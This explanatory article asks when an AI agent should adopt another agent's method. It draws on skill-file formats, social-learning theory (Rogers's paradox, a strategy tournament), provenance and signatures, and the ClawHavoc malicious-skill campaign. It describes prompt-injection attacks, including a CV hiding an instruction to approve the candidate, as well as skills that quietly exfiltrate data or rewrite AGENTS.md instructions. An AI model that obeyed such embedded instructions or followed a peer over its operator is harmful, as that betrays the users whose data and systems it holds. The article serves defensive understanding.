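# When an AI Agent Should Trust and Adopt a Method Shown by Another Agent

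## What does it mean to adopt another agent's method?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes actions as well as producing text. The model receives a task and writes a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, open a web page or query a database. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task as done. What an agent can change depends on its tools and on its permissions, meaning the files, accounts and networks that the software lets those tools reach. Of two agents that use the same model, one may have a temporary folder that is deleted when the session ends, while the other has an administrator's password to a live system.

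A method is a procedure an agent can reuse for the same kind of task, as distinct from a single fact or answer. An agent can work one out by trial and error (individual learning), which takes time and computation, or learn one from what others do or say (social learning). The agent that shows or publishes the method is the source, and the agent deciding whether to use it is the adopter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists what such a procedure contains: when to act, how to do the work, which failures to expect, and how to judge that the job is finished. These details make a method more useful than a description, but also more dangerous. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, describes a recalled fact as evidence for the model to weigh and a recalled skill as an action it can call. It argues that the requirements for authorizing and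 reversing a skill should therefore be stricter.

Suppose a coding agent maintains a company's order database. Part of its work is migration, which means changing the database's structure, say by splitting one table into two, and moving the existing records across without losing any. It does this slowly, copying the records in batches, checking each batch and keeping the old table until the end. While looking for help with a large migration, it finds a skill file that another company's agent wrote and described as making migrations much faster. The database agent has write access to the live system and must decide whether to use the file.

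### How a method reaches an agent

A skill file is a written procedure that an agent reads when it does a task. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) points out that because the file is only text, agents can revise, copy and share it without changing the model. One widely used format, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2025, is a folder with a single required file named SKILL.md. Public marketplaces already hold hundreds of thousands of these packages. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the agent reads only the name and short description of every installed skill. When a request seems to match a description, it reads the full instructions. If those refer to other files or scripts, it opens or runs them too, but it can run a script without reading the code,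 so that the model sees only the output. The database agent could therefore follow the peer's file exactly without reading the program that rewrites its tables.

Skill files are the tidiest way to pass a method from one agent to another. A peer on the same project may also send its method in a message. An agent may instead watch a peer work, or read the log of a finished run, and infer the procedure, but then it has to guess which steps mattered. When a method comes from a shared forum, its author is often a stranger who was addressing another reader's problem. A developer may also train a model on transcripts of other agents at work, so the agent acquires the method without deciding to. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) groups training sets with retrieved documents as "supply-chain data" and observes that most research treats both as trusted.

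### Four depths of adoption

An agent can use a method for one task, store it for later, pass it to other agents, or have it trained into the model. These forms of adoption differ mainly in how hard they are to undo.

An agent that has used another agent's method once has one task to inspect. If it backed up the database first, it can restore the backup and return to its old method.

A stored method will run again, perhaps months later, on a task that nobody had in mind when it was stored. Li and colleagues find that, in the usual skill arrangement, one approval at installation covers every later session and every action the skill may direct. It also covers later edits, because the approval attaches to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its text. To undo a stored method, the adopter has to notice the fault, delete the file and trace every job done with it. Even that may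 not be enough, since a skill that can write to the file system can alter the standing instructions that many agents load at startup (in files with names like AGENTS.md), and those changes remain after the skill is deleted.

Once the agent passes the method on, cleaning up depends on other people. Li and colleagues note that a skill withdrawn from a marketplace remains in downstream repositories and on the machines of people who installed it. Other agents may have revised it by then, so a search for the original text would miss the revised versions.

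A method learned through training is not stored as text in the model. *Workflow-to-Skill* (2026) describes skill files as editable, versionable and open to audit, in contrast to behavior latent in a model. A developer who trains a model on a bad method has no file to delete. They must find the effect by testing, then either retrain the model or return to an earlier version, which loses whatever else the training taught. Until they do, every agent running on that model has the fault.

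The order is only a tendency, because using a method once and destroying the only copy of a table is worse than storing a skill that the agent never uses.

### Evidence, proposals and commands

Text from a peer can be evidence, a proposal, or an attempted command. "This migration took eleven minutes on forty million rows" is evidence, good or bad, about the world and also about the peer. "Drop the indexes before copying and rebuild them afterwards" is a proposal, which the adopter can judge on its merits. "Run this script now, and do not trouble the operator with it" is an attempted command. The last two are both imperatives, so grammar does not distinguish a proposal from a command. Skill files, like recipes, are written largely in imperatives without placing the reader under orders.

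Authority, the right to tell the agent what to do, belongs to its user and its operator (the person or firm that deploys it). They own the database, they gave the agent access for their own purposes, and they bear the loss if something goes wrong. A peer has none of these claims. If sending the agent a message were enough to gain authority, anyone able to place text where the agent will read it would in effect hold the agent's permissions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that permission to publish product pages that assistants read does not give a firm authority to direct the user's agent.

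The large developers have written this into their rules. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes principals, whose instructions count, from everyone else in a conversation, and puts other AI agents in the second group unless they hold a principal's role. This includes other copies of Claude, so when one instance delegates work to others, it treats their replies as information, not instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks sources of instruction from the company's root rules down through developers and users, and gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command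 fundamentally unchanged.

A user can authorize an agent to follow instructions from another source, though, and often does so implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to obey the project's AGENTS.md file. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which presents a monitor for catching attacks, interprets this authority broadly. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, instructions in that email do not count as an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) is stricter, holding that trust in a source does not authorize every instruction it contains and that delegated authority stays within the user's task and the governing policy. The stricter view seems right for methods. An operator who tells the database agent to try the peer's skill has authorized a migration, but not the change to the backup schedule in step nine. *AgentWatcher* also exempts benign instructions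 that the user's task requires, and some exemption of this kind is necessary because an agent would otherwise have to treat every recipe as an attack.

Prompt injection exploits this gap. Someone writes text that an agent will read as material, intending the agent to act on it as an instruction. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the resulting failure as a model following embedded instructions as if the user had given them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who writes under that name, gives the textbook example. A recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to ignore the model's other instructions and approve the application. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he traces the weakness to how language models work. A database can keep commands and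 data in separate channels, whereas a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it holds privileges an outsider can persuade it to use, and thinks the flaw may never be fully curable.

Skill files make the attacker's work easier because a malicious instruction looks like the rest of the file, whereas a command hidden in a CV looks out of place once somebody finds it. Li and colleagues add that the framework gives an installed skill the same authority as the operator's own text. To protect itself, the adopter therefore has to ask what each step in a peer's file would do and whether the operator's task calls for it. Checking whether the file contains commands is not enough, because every skill file does.

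Limits on access help in the meantime. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the authority an agent still holds after an attacker has redirected it as the decisive backstop. David C endorses a rule that while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The database agent could read the peer's file with its write access switched off, which would protect it while it reads. But to use the method, it must eventually switch that access back on, and by then it needs to have judged the method itself.

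### Four ways for a method to be wrong

Deciding whether to adopt another agent's method involves four separate judgments: where the method came from (provenance), whether its source can produce methods that work (competence), what the source is trying to achieve (intent), and whether the method suits the adopter's task (fit). A method that passes any three of these can still do harm if it fails the fourth.

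Suppose an able and well-meaning peer wrote a migration procedure that suits the company's database perfectly, but a faulty copying job cut off the last section, which explains how to roll back. The author did nothing wrong, but the procedure fails on provenance because the text the agent received is not the text the author wrote.

Now suppose the agent copies the method exactly, and the peer is honest but mistaken. The peer sped up the migration by turning off the checks that tie each order to a customer. It timed its runs but did not inspect the results, so it never learned that the migration leaves orphaned records. This is a failure of competence, which the peer's honesty does not protect against.

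In the opposite case, only the source's intent is bad. The source is an expert, the file is genuine, and the migration is fast and correct, but the script also sends the customer table to an outside address. The adopter can't detect that step from good results on the visible task.

Fit is the easiest to overlook because the method and its source can both be sound. The peer can lock each table for twenty minutes while it works because its company closes at night. The adopter's company takes orders around the clock, so the same lock would stop sales.

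### The adoption threshold

How sure must the adopter be before it goes ahead? Let p be its probability that the method is sound, b the gain from adopting a sound method, and L the loss from adopting an unsound one. Refusing, which here means carrying on with the slow method, counts as 0. Adopting without a test then has an expected value of

p × b − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only when

p > L / (b + L).

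The right-hand side is the adoption threshold. If a faster migration gains 1 and a botched one loses 9, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. At that point, the gains from nine good adoptions offset the loss from one bad one.

A threshold of 0.9 is hard to reach because a method is sound only if the answers on provenance, competence, intent and fit are all favorable. If an adopter is 97% sure of provenance, and 97% sure of each later answer given the earlier ones, its confidence that the method is sound is 0.97 to the fourth power, or about 0.885. Since this is below the threshold, the adopter should refuse the method or learn more first, and a trial with limited stakes is often the obvious way to do that.

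How confident the agent must be before adopting the method depends only on the ratio of L, the loss if it fails, to b, the benefit if it works. On a practice database full of invented orders, L might equal b, and the agent would need to be only 50% sure. On a system where a failed migration does 99 times as much harm as a successful one does good, it needs to be 99% sure.

Reversibility also affects the threshold through L. Suppose a backup lets the company recover from nine in ten bad migrations with a loss of 0.5 each, while the tenth still causes the full loss of 9. The expected loss falls to 1.35 and the threshold to about 0.57. OpenAI asks its models to take such precautions, including dry runs and backups before irreversible steps, although Mowshowitz reports that users have been able to override that part of the guidance since October 2026. A backup can't undo the theft of a customer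 list, however. L is an average over the ways a method can be unsound, and the irreversible part of it usually comes from malice. If four in five unsound methods waste an afternoon, a loss of 1, and the fifth leaks the list, a loss of 41, the average is 9. Evidence that rules out the leak would lower L to 1 and the threshold to 0.5, apart from any effect on p.

How deeply an agent adopts a method matters for a similar reason. Storing a method for reuse multiplies the gains if it is sound and the losses if it is unsound, so repeated use alone need not require stronger evidence. The agent does need stronger evidence if the method would be hard to abandon, because it would bear that difficulty only if the method turned out to be unsound.

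Setting the payoff for refusing at zero also assumes that the database agent already has a method that works. If it had none, and leaving the migration undone had a payoff of −2, adopting would beat refusing whenever p exceeded (9 − 2)/(1 + 9), or 0.7. A peer that wants its method adopted can therefore gain by making refusal look harmful, so the adopter should estimate that harm from its own operator's situation, not from the peer's description.

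## When does copying pay better than working alone?

The adoption threshold treats p, the probability that a method is sound, as a fixed input. But when many agents learn from one another, p depends on how many of them still work things out for themselves. Anthropologists and biologists have modeled this dependence in animals and people since the 1980s. One of their best-known results is that copying can spread through a population without leaving anyone better off.

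### Rogers's model

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species in a changing environment, where a behavior that served one generation may fail the next. Some members are individual learners, which find out for themselves what works now, at some loss of fitness. The rest are social learners, which copy a random member of the previous generation. In Rogers's example, a rat that samples strange food will occasionally eat poison, while a rat that copies an elder runs less of that risk but never discovers a new food.

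Suppose a correct behavior is worth 1 and an outdated one is worth nothing. Individual learning always succeeds but costs 0.4, and copying is free. With probability 0.1 per generation, the environment changes and every earlier behavior stops working. (This is the simplified form in *Model 18*, an online tutorial that turns the model into a simulation. Rogers's own equations give the same payoffs.)

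An individual learner gets a payoff of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 whatever the others do. The first copier in a population of individual learners gets an expected payoff of 0.9, because the behavior it copies was correct a generation ago and has a 90% chance of still being correct.

As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers. Let x be the share of the population that copies. The behavior a copier picks up goes back to an individual learner one generation ago with probability 1 − x, two generations ago with probability x(1 − x), and so on. For each generation that has passed, the behavior has a 0.9 chance of having stayed correct. Adding up all the possibilities gives the copier's expected payoff:

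0.9(1 − x) / (1 − 0.9x)

| Share that copies | A copier earns | An individual learner earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Five sixths | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Copying keeps spreading while it has a higher payoff than learning alone. The two payoffs are equal when 0.9(1 − x) = 0.6(1 − 0.9x), which gives x = 5/6. Five members in six then copy, and the average payoff is 0.6, the same as when nobody copied. Later writers named this Rogers' paradox.

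Copiers rely on discoveries that others make. *Model 18* compares them to scrounger birds, which follow other birds to food instead of finding it. Each copier avoids the 0.4 deducted for individual learning, but also leaves one fewer member learning from the current environment. When five sixths of the population copy, a copied behavior is correct only 60% of the time, and the lost accuracy cancels the whole benefit of avoiding that deduction. The population would do best with a little over half its members copying, but it doesn't stay there because each individual learner could still earn more by switching to copying.

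Slower change does not raise the average. If the environment changed with probability 0.01, about 98% of the population would end up copying, but everyone would still earn 0.6. In *Model 18*, copiers take over almost completely and earn more only when the environment never changes.

A single adopter can still benefit from copying. The first copier gains whenever the chance that a method is out of date is smaller than the share of its value that would be lost by learning alone, here 0.1 against 0.4. But the adopter needs to know how much independent work supports what it copies. If the database agent finds thirty migration guides that all descend from one old original, it should put p closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. In Rogers's model, natural selection spreads copying, and operators could have the same effect by keeping whichever habit uses fewer resources.

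### Copy, check, and learn alone if the copy fails

Rogers noted that in the model, copiers do not favor successful individuals or better behaviors, individual learning never improves a copied behavior, and nobody chooses how to learn based on the quality of the available information. Much of the later work adds these missing features.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a learner that copies first and then learns alone only if the copied behavior proves unsatisfactory. Suppose everyone learns this way and checking costs nothing. Every member then ends each generation with a correct behavior. Nine times in ten the copy is still good and costs nothing, and one time in ten the learner discards it and pays 0.4 to learn alone. The average payoff is

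1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96

compared with 0.6 in Rogers's population. Copying now makes the population better off, because its members go back to the environment exactly when the old behavior has stopped working.

Checking usually takes effort, though. If each check lowers a learner's payoff by k, a population of critical learners earns 0.96 − k, which beats individual learning as long as k is below 0.36. But a blind copier living among critical learners skips the check and earns 0.9. Once k exceeds 0.06, blind copying earns more and begins to spread, because blind copiers benefit from the checks that others make. With k at 0.1, the population settles with four ninths of its members copying blindly, and everyone earns about 0.83. In general, the mixed population earns 1 − k/0.6, which falls to 0.6, the payoff from individual learning, at k = 0.24. Above that, critical learners die out and Rogers's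 result returns, even though a population made up only of critical learners would still beat individual learning until k reached 0.36.

Enquist and colleagues found critical learning stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable or social learning costs much more than individual learning. How often individual learning succeeds has little effect on this stability. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, tested critical learning on a simulated grid of 6,400 individuals, along with the reverse strategy of learning alone first and copying only after failing. Both strategies could resolve Rogers' paradox, but in some conditions pure random copying beat both. Where individuals learned from their neighbors, copying could spread even while it pushed the average payoff below that of individual learners.

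The model also assumes that a learner can tell when a copied behavior does not suit the environment, even if it does not know what would. This is a strong assumption for methods. The database agent will notice within seconds that a migration script has crashed, but it may not notice for months that a script left orphaned records. Until then, it is copying blindly, even though it believes it has checked the script.

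According to *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson pointed out that Rogers's result is not paradoxical if the only benefit of copying is to avoid the effort of learning. Copying can raise the average, which is another way out of the paradox, when it also improves what individuals find out for themselves. For example, an agent stops being a scrounger when it adopts a peer's migration procedure, repairs a weak step and publishes the repaired version.

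### A tournament for learning strategies

Rogers's copiers choose at random from what the previous generation did. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) describes a computer tournament that allowed much cleverer copiers. The organizers offered €10,000 for the best strategy for deciding when and how to learn.

The simulated environment contained 100 behaviors, each with its own payoff. Most payoffs were small, a few were large, and any of them could change from one round to the next. In each round an agent made one of three moves. With *Innovate*, it learned a random behavior it did not yet know and that behavior's exact payoff. With *Observe*, it saw a behavior that another agent was using at that moment and an estimate of the payoff, either of which could be wrong. With *Exploit*, it used a behavior it already knew. Only *Exploit* earned anything, so both kinds of learning took up a round without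 income. Agents died at random after 50 rounds on average, and those with higher average earnings left more offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

The tournament drew 104 entries. They first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under a range of conditions. The top strategies did nearly all their learning by *Observe*, although *Innovate* carried no greater penalty. This surprised the organizers, because most earlier theory had predicted a mixture of the two. Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap's entry, discountmachine, won both stages. When the organizers rewrote it to learn only by *Innovate*, it came last among the ten.

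Copying a lot was not enough to do well. Entries that spent many of their rounds learning did worse, and so did those that sometimes waited too long before their first *Exploit*. The successful ones learned when average payoffs fell, a sign that the environment had changed, and otherwise played *Exploit*. Discountmachine was also the only finalist to estimate the future payoff from a round of learning and weigh it against exploiting what it already knew, so it spread its learning more evenly over an agent's life than its rivals did.

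The two leading strategies also marked down old information. Suppose an agent learned i rounds ago that a behavior pays w. Let e be its estimate of the chance that a payoff changes in any one round, and m the average payoff of all behaviors. They valued the behavior at

w(1 − e)^i + m(1 − (1 − e)^i)

The first term covers the possibility that nothing has changed, and the second covers the possibility that the payoff has changed and is now unknown. If w is 10, m is 2 and e is 0.1, a ten-round-old observation is worth about 4.8, and a twenty-round-old one about 3.0. Discountmachine discounted what it had learned from others even more steeply when the environment was changeable. The database agent can apply the same reasoning to a peer's report of an eleven-minute migration. If the report is a year old and the database software has had four releases since, it is weak evidence of how the method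 performs today.

Copying did so well in the tournament because an agent playing *Exploit* normally used the best behavior it knew, so anyone watching saw a behavior that the agent had already selected from those it knew. Payoffs followed an exponential distribution. If a random discovery is worth 1 on average, the better of two is worth 1.5 on average and the best of five about 2.3. This advantage was large enough that copying did well even though 53% of *Observe* moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behavior it saw. When the organizers changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from this selection, copying performed poorly.

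Even the purest copiers in the tournament could test what they had copied, because performing a behavior revealed its actual payoff. A critic might therefore say that they were also learning for themselves. *Social Learning Strategies* (Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, 2018), a review co-written by two of the tournament's organizers, replies that the claim concerned how agents acquire new behaviors, not how they learn the payoffs of behaviors they already have. That reply defends the tournament's conclusion as worded, but the copiers' chance to test what they copied still matters to an agent deciding whether to adopt a method.

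### Who keeps searching?

Rogers's problem persisted in the tournament. Higher-ranking entries tended to have lower payoffs when each had a population to itself, and all the strategies playing together had lower payoffs than some low-ranking ones did alone. Rendell calls this a parasitic effect, in which heavy copiers invade a population that mixes copying with individual learning, benefit from its discoveries and lower its payoffs. Populations of pure copiers relied on copying errors for new behaviors, since a copier occasionally picked up a random behavior instead of the one it had observed. Without these errors, they could not keep their payoffs high.

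In 2026, Jha and colleagues rebuilt the tournament with language models and saw the same loss of independent search, as agents converged on the options their peers had already found.

How much searching a population needs is less clear. Choi (2024), in *Who, When, How (Not) to Imitate?*, ran simulations in which imitation rates of up to 98% could in some cases be efficient for a group. Unselective imitation worked well in groups of similar agents, provided that agents had to reach a minimum age before others could imitate them. In a follow-up to the 2010 tournament, *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, Eriksson, Miu and colleagues (2024) let entries improve existing behaviors as well as learn new ones. Refined behaviors produced higher payoffs as individuals converged on a few successful ones, and these conditions also favored blind copying. Shared skill files resemble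 this setting more than Rogers's, since agents can revise them as they pass them on. A widely used file may well contain more accumulated work than any one agent could repeat. But some agents still have to do the refining, and a population that has settled on a few files has few alternatives if one of them turns out to be bad.

### What the tournament left out

Agents in the tournament could not deceive one another. *Observe* showed only behaviors that other agents were using for their own benefit, and errors were random. A published skill file has no such guarantee, since its author may never have run it and may have written it to be copied. The filtering that made copying worthwhile assumes that a source shows the best method it knows, but a hostile source chooses methods for their effect on the adopter.

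Agents also could not recognize or talk to one another, so they could not choose whom to copy. A behavior had the same payoff for every agent that performed it, so a method could be out of date but could not suit one agent and fail another. No payoff was negative, so a careless copier could at worst lose some rounds to a poor behavior. Nothing corresponded to the botched migration, whose loss is nine times the gain from a good one.

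The tournament is therefore good evidence that a competent source's working habits are worth copying when the source is honest and faces the same problem. It provides no evidence about a source's intent, and its results in favor of copying cannot be applied to a live database because the losses in the tournament were so small.

### "When" and "who" strategies

If copying helps only in some conditions, learners should be selective. The biologist Kevin Laland, another of the tournament's organizers, calls the rules for choosing when and whom to copy "social learning strategies". Under "when" strategies, learners copy when their current behavior brings poor results, when learning alone would be hard or risky, or when they are uncertain what to do. "Who" strategies identify whom to copy, for example the most successful individual, the majority, an elder, a relative or a friend. A learner can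 follow such a strategy without knowing it.

Kendal and colleagues collect evidence that people and animals behave in these ways. In one experiment, people had to judge whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles. They chose to see other people's answers more often when the trial was hard and when they had recently given up a lot to find out alone. Adults who report little confidence in their own judgment also rely more on others, and bats and bumblebees copy when their current behavior brings little reward. Children prefer to copy older and more popular people, and chimpanzees prefer to copy dominant individuals and those that have done well at similar tasks.

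Language model agents show some of the same pattern. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave groups of five agents hidden mathematical functions to predict, a limited number of test queries and a message board that nobody told them to use. The agents posted more when more of their functions overlapped, and least when they had the most queries. Posting is not the same as adopting, but it varied with how hard it was to learn alone and how relevant the others' knowledge was, as the theory predicts.

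The review's main correction to the older picture is that these copying strategies are flexible biases rather than fixed rules. Children tend to learn new skills from adults but take their preferences in toys and clothes from other children. People follow a majority mainly when the group largely agrees. One study found nine strategies in use at once across a group of adults, so asking which single strategy a species follows makes little sense.

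The strategies can also go wrong. Fijian villagers trust a successful yam grower's advice about medicinal plants, though skill at growing yams isn't evidence of knowledge about medicine. Children copy steps that plainly contribute nothing to the result, especially when the task is hard and they are unsure how to do it. And when individuals set aside what they know to follow others' earlier decisions, a bad choice can spread through a whole group, which is called an informational cascade.

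Another difficulty with the "when" strategies is that an agent following them copies on hard and unfamiliar tasks, where it is often least able to tell whether a copied method has worked. Needing help is a good reason to look for a peer's method, but it doesn't make the method sound.

### Watching or exploring

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that estimates what an observer would learn by watching another agent and compares this with exploring alone. This calculation replaces rules such as "copy when learning alone is costly", which set no threshold for copying and don't cover cases where a capable peer is busy with something else.

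The test was a treasure hunt. A player has to reach one of three chests, and a red or blue barrier may block the way. To pass it, the player needs an amulet of the same color, which only one of the wizards of that color has. The player doesn't know which wizard has it, but a second, computer-controlled character does. At each step the player can watch this character move, for a small penalty, or make a move, for a larger one.

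The model works from the other character's moves back to its likely goal, simulates where it will go next, and asks how much that knowledge would shorten the player's own route. It watches only if

cost of watching + expected cost of the route afterwards < expected cost of exploring now

and it makes this comparison again at every step. The other character's skill is not enough to make it worth watching. If it is after a chest that needs a blue amulet and the player needs a red one, its moves give away nothing useful. Nor is there much point in watching from a distance when the player is standing next to the only two wizards who could have the amulet.

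Ying and colleagues recruited 222 people to play. The number of steps they watched on each map correlated with the model's prediction at 0.83. On one map they watched for about three steps. When the designers added two more wizards, so that it took longer to see which one the character was heading for, people watched for seven. Across all maps, players spent 77.4 points on average and the model spent 76.7. A version of the model that always watched to the end spent 86.0. A version that weighed the points it would spend but assumed the other character shared its goal did little better, at 83.7. Much of the benefit thus came from working out whether the other character was solving the same problem.

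The players had it easier than most adopters, since they knew that the character had full knowledge and it had no reason to mislead them. Still, the comparison carries over to the question of whether a peer's method is worth studying. Suppose the database agent would spend 20 units of computation developing a faster migration alone. Studying the peer's file costs 3, and adapting it costs another 5 if the peer's problem resembles its own. If not, the agent is back to spending 20. With q as the probability of a resemblance, studying the file first costs

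3 + 5q + 20(1 − q)

on average, which is less than 20 when q is above 0.2. A better than one-in-five chance of relevance is enough to justify reading the file, with write access switched off. Running it on the live system still requires the agent to be 90% sure that the method is sound.

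## What does knowing a method's origin tell an agent?

Before the database agent can judge the peer whose migration file it found, it has to know who that peer is and whether anyone has changed the file since the peer wrote it. The agent could learn both from a complete provenance record, but most skill files come with only part of one. Even a complete record doesn't show whether the method is good.

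### What a provenance record can contain

The first entry, the author, is optional in Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format of SKILL.md files and requires only a name and description for each skill. An author and version number can go in an optional block of free text, where anyone can type any name. The format has no field for a signature. Google Cloud's skill records also use a free-form block for authors and versions.

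The publisher, who released the file, may not be its author. For example, a company may package an employee's work, or a stranger may release a copy. Registries usually have more information about publishers than about authors, because a publisher generally has to log in.

A record can also track edits. GitHub (2026), which hosts the files behind most public skills, released a command called gh skill in April. When it installs a skill, it writes the source repository, the version, and a hash of the source folder into the skill's file. The hash is a short string that changes whenever the folder's contents do. These details stay in the file when a user or an agent moves the skill to another project. The command can later compare the hash with the one at the source and detect a change even if nobody altered the version number. An adopter can also pin a skill to one version so that automatic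 updates skip it.

A skill also has dependencies, the other software it relies on. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how, when and where a build system produced a piece of software. The record lists the build system, the inputs it received and the components it fetched, each with an address and a hash. If a build script downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive, the record should list both. But SLSA requires only a "best effort" to make this list complete, even at Build Level 3, and the record is only as reliable as the build system that fills it in. The signing company SignPath notes that these records also do not name a publisher. An adopter can check that the listed repository is the one it expected, or rely on a separate signature.

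An agent may fetch some of what a skill uses while the skill runs, and a hash of the skill's folder does not cover that material. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which about one in eight referred the agent to an untrusted outside source of instructions. The record should therefore name each outside source, and the adopter should treat each one as a separate method with its own origin. Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that a skill can change after review, so a record of a review should identify the exact version the reviewer saw.

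The last entry is the chain of agents that relayed the method. If one agent wrote the migration procedure, a second shortened it and a third posted it on a forum, a full record would list all three agents, with the version each received and the version each released. None of the formats above requires this chain.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as the 64 characters produced by the common function SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, changing even one comma produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two agents can therefore check whether they hold the same migration file by comparing hashes. But a hash doesn't show who made the file, and anyone able to replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash printed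 next to it.

A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches that hash and was made with the private key. The publisher also attaches a certificate that links the public key to a name, issued by an authority the adopter already trusts.

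NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes. Each skill is a folder, and NVIDIA signs a list of its files and their hashes, so one signature covers the instructions, scripts and reference material. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends a strict check, which fails if anyone has altered or added a file. The sample command in NVIDIA's announcement allows added files, so an adopter that uses it gets a weaker check. The certificate is in the same GitHub repository as the skills, so an adopter that downloads both together is still trusting whoever controls that repository. It would be safer to get the certificate separately.

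A valid signature shows that the holder of a key released these exact bytes, but not that the holder is competent or honest, or that the key's owner still controls it. NVIDIA warns that signing "does not prove a skill is safe" and scans and reviews skills before signing them. It also publishes a skill card with each signed skill, listing who built the skill, what it depends on and its known limitations. The limitations may help an adopter judge whether the skill suits its task, but they are the publisher's own account.

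The adopter in the earlier example was 97% sure of each of the four judgments, which left it just short of the 0.9 confidence it needed for the live database. If a signature makes it certain of the provenance, its confidence rises to 0.97³, or about 0.913, and it can go ahead. But if the publisher is a stranger whom the adopter considers only 80% likely to be competent, its confidence is only 0.8 × 0.97², or about 0.75, even with the signature.

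A signature also helps indirectly, by letting the adopter connect this file to everything else released under the same key and to whatever is known about how those releases turned out.

### What registries and agent cards guarantee

How much a publisher's name means depends on what the registry checked before displaying it. ClawHub is the main marketplace for OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, every release is published under an owner account, and ClawHub checks that the uploader may publish for that owner. The release stays hidden until it passes automated security checks. Publishers cannot label their own skills with topics such as "official" or "verified". According to OpenClaw's *how it works*, each listing shows the owner, published versions, stated source, change log and security scan result.

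ClawHub has stricter rules for plugins, a related kind of package. If a plugin's name begins with an owner's name, only that owner can publish it. The owner can also tie automated releases to one GitHub repository and one build procedure, so that the registry accepts them without a stored password.

Other marketplaces guarantee less. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that Skills.sh does not authenticate publishers. It lists a skill when users install it with the site's tool, and it fetches the files from GitHub each time, so a listing is only a pointer to a name on another site. On Skills.sh and a second marketplace, the team found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven repositories with abandoned names that a stranger could have taken over. Users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers kept the names reserved and told the marketplaces.

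A method may also come straight from another agent, and the adopter then needs to identify that agent. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that agents use to find and message one another. Each agent that uses it publishes an agent card, a file with its name, abilities and address. *A2A agent cards*, on specification.website, lists the name and version among the required fields and the provider and signatures among the optional ones. Google Cloud's version of the card has fields for both the provider and signatures. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post by a software vendor, adds that the reader of a signed card still needs a policy on which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a key is revoked.

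A signature on the card doesn't cover the files the agent later sends. Even after the database agent confirms that it is talking to the other company's agent, that agent could send it a migration file copied from a forum.

### ClawHavoc

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026, and on February 1 it disclosed a coordinated campaign now known as ClawHavoc. By February 5, according to Li and colleagues, the security team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts. One account had published 677 of them. The skills had names similar to those of popular, legitimate ones and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

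At the time, a person needed a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub. ClawHub could have correctly certified that each of the 1,184 skills came from the account shown beside it. But users recognized a skill's name and took it as evidence of who had made it, which nothing in the system guaranteed. Signatures alone would not have changed this, since the twelve accounts could have signed everything they released. A rule that reserves an owner's name for that owner, like the one ClawHub now has for plugins, addresses the problem more directly, but the adopter still has to know which owner to look for.

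Li and colleagues point out that nobody could have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance, because no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. Users who could not check a publisher relied on popularity, which the campaign had also inflated. The accounts became informative only after the first discoveries. Once an auditor has traced one malicious skill to an account, the other 676 skills under that account are suspect too. Where new accounts are easy to create, an adopter can therefore learn more from a publisher's bad record than from the absence of one.

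### How many public skills are malicious?

When the agent knows nothing about a publisher, its best starting estimate comes from the whole marketplace, but three audits from the winter of 2025–26 give very different figures.

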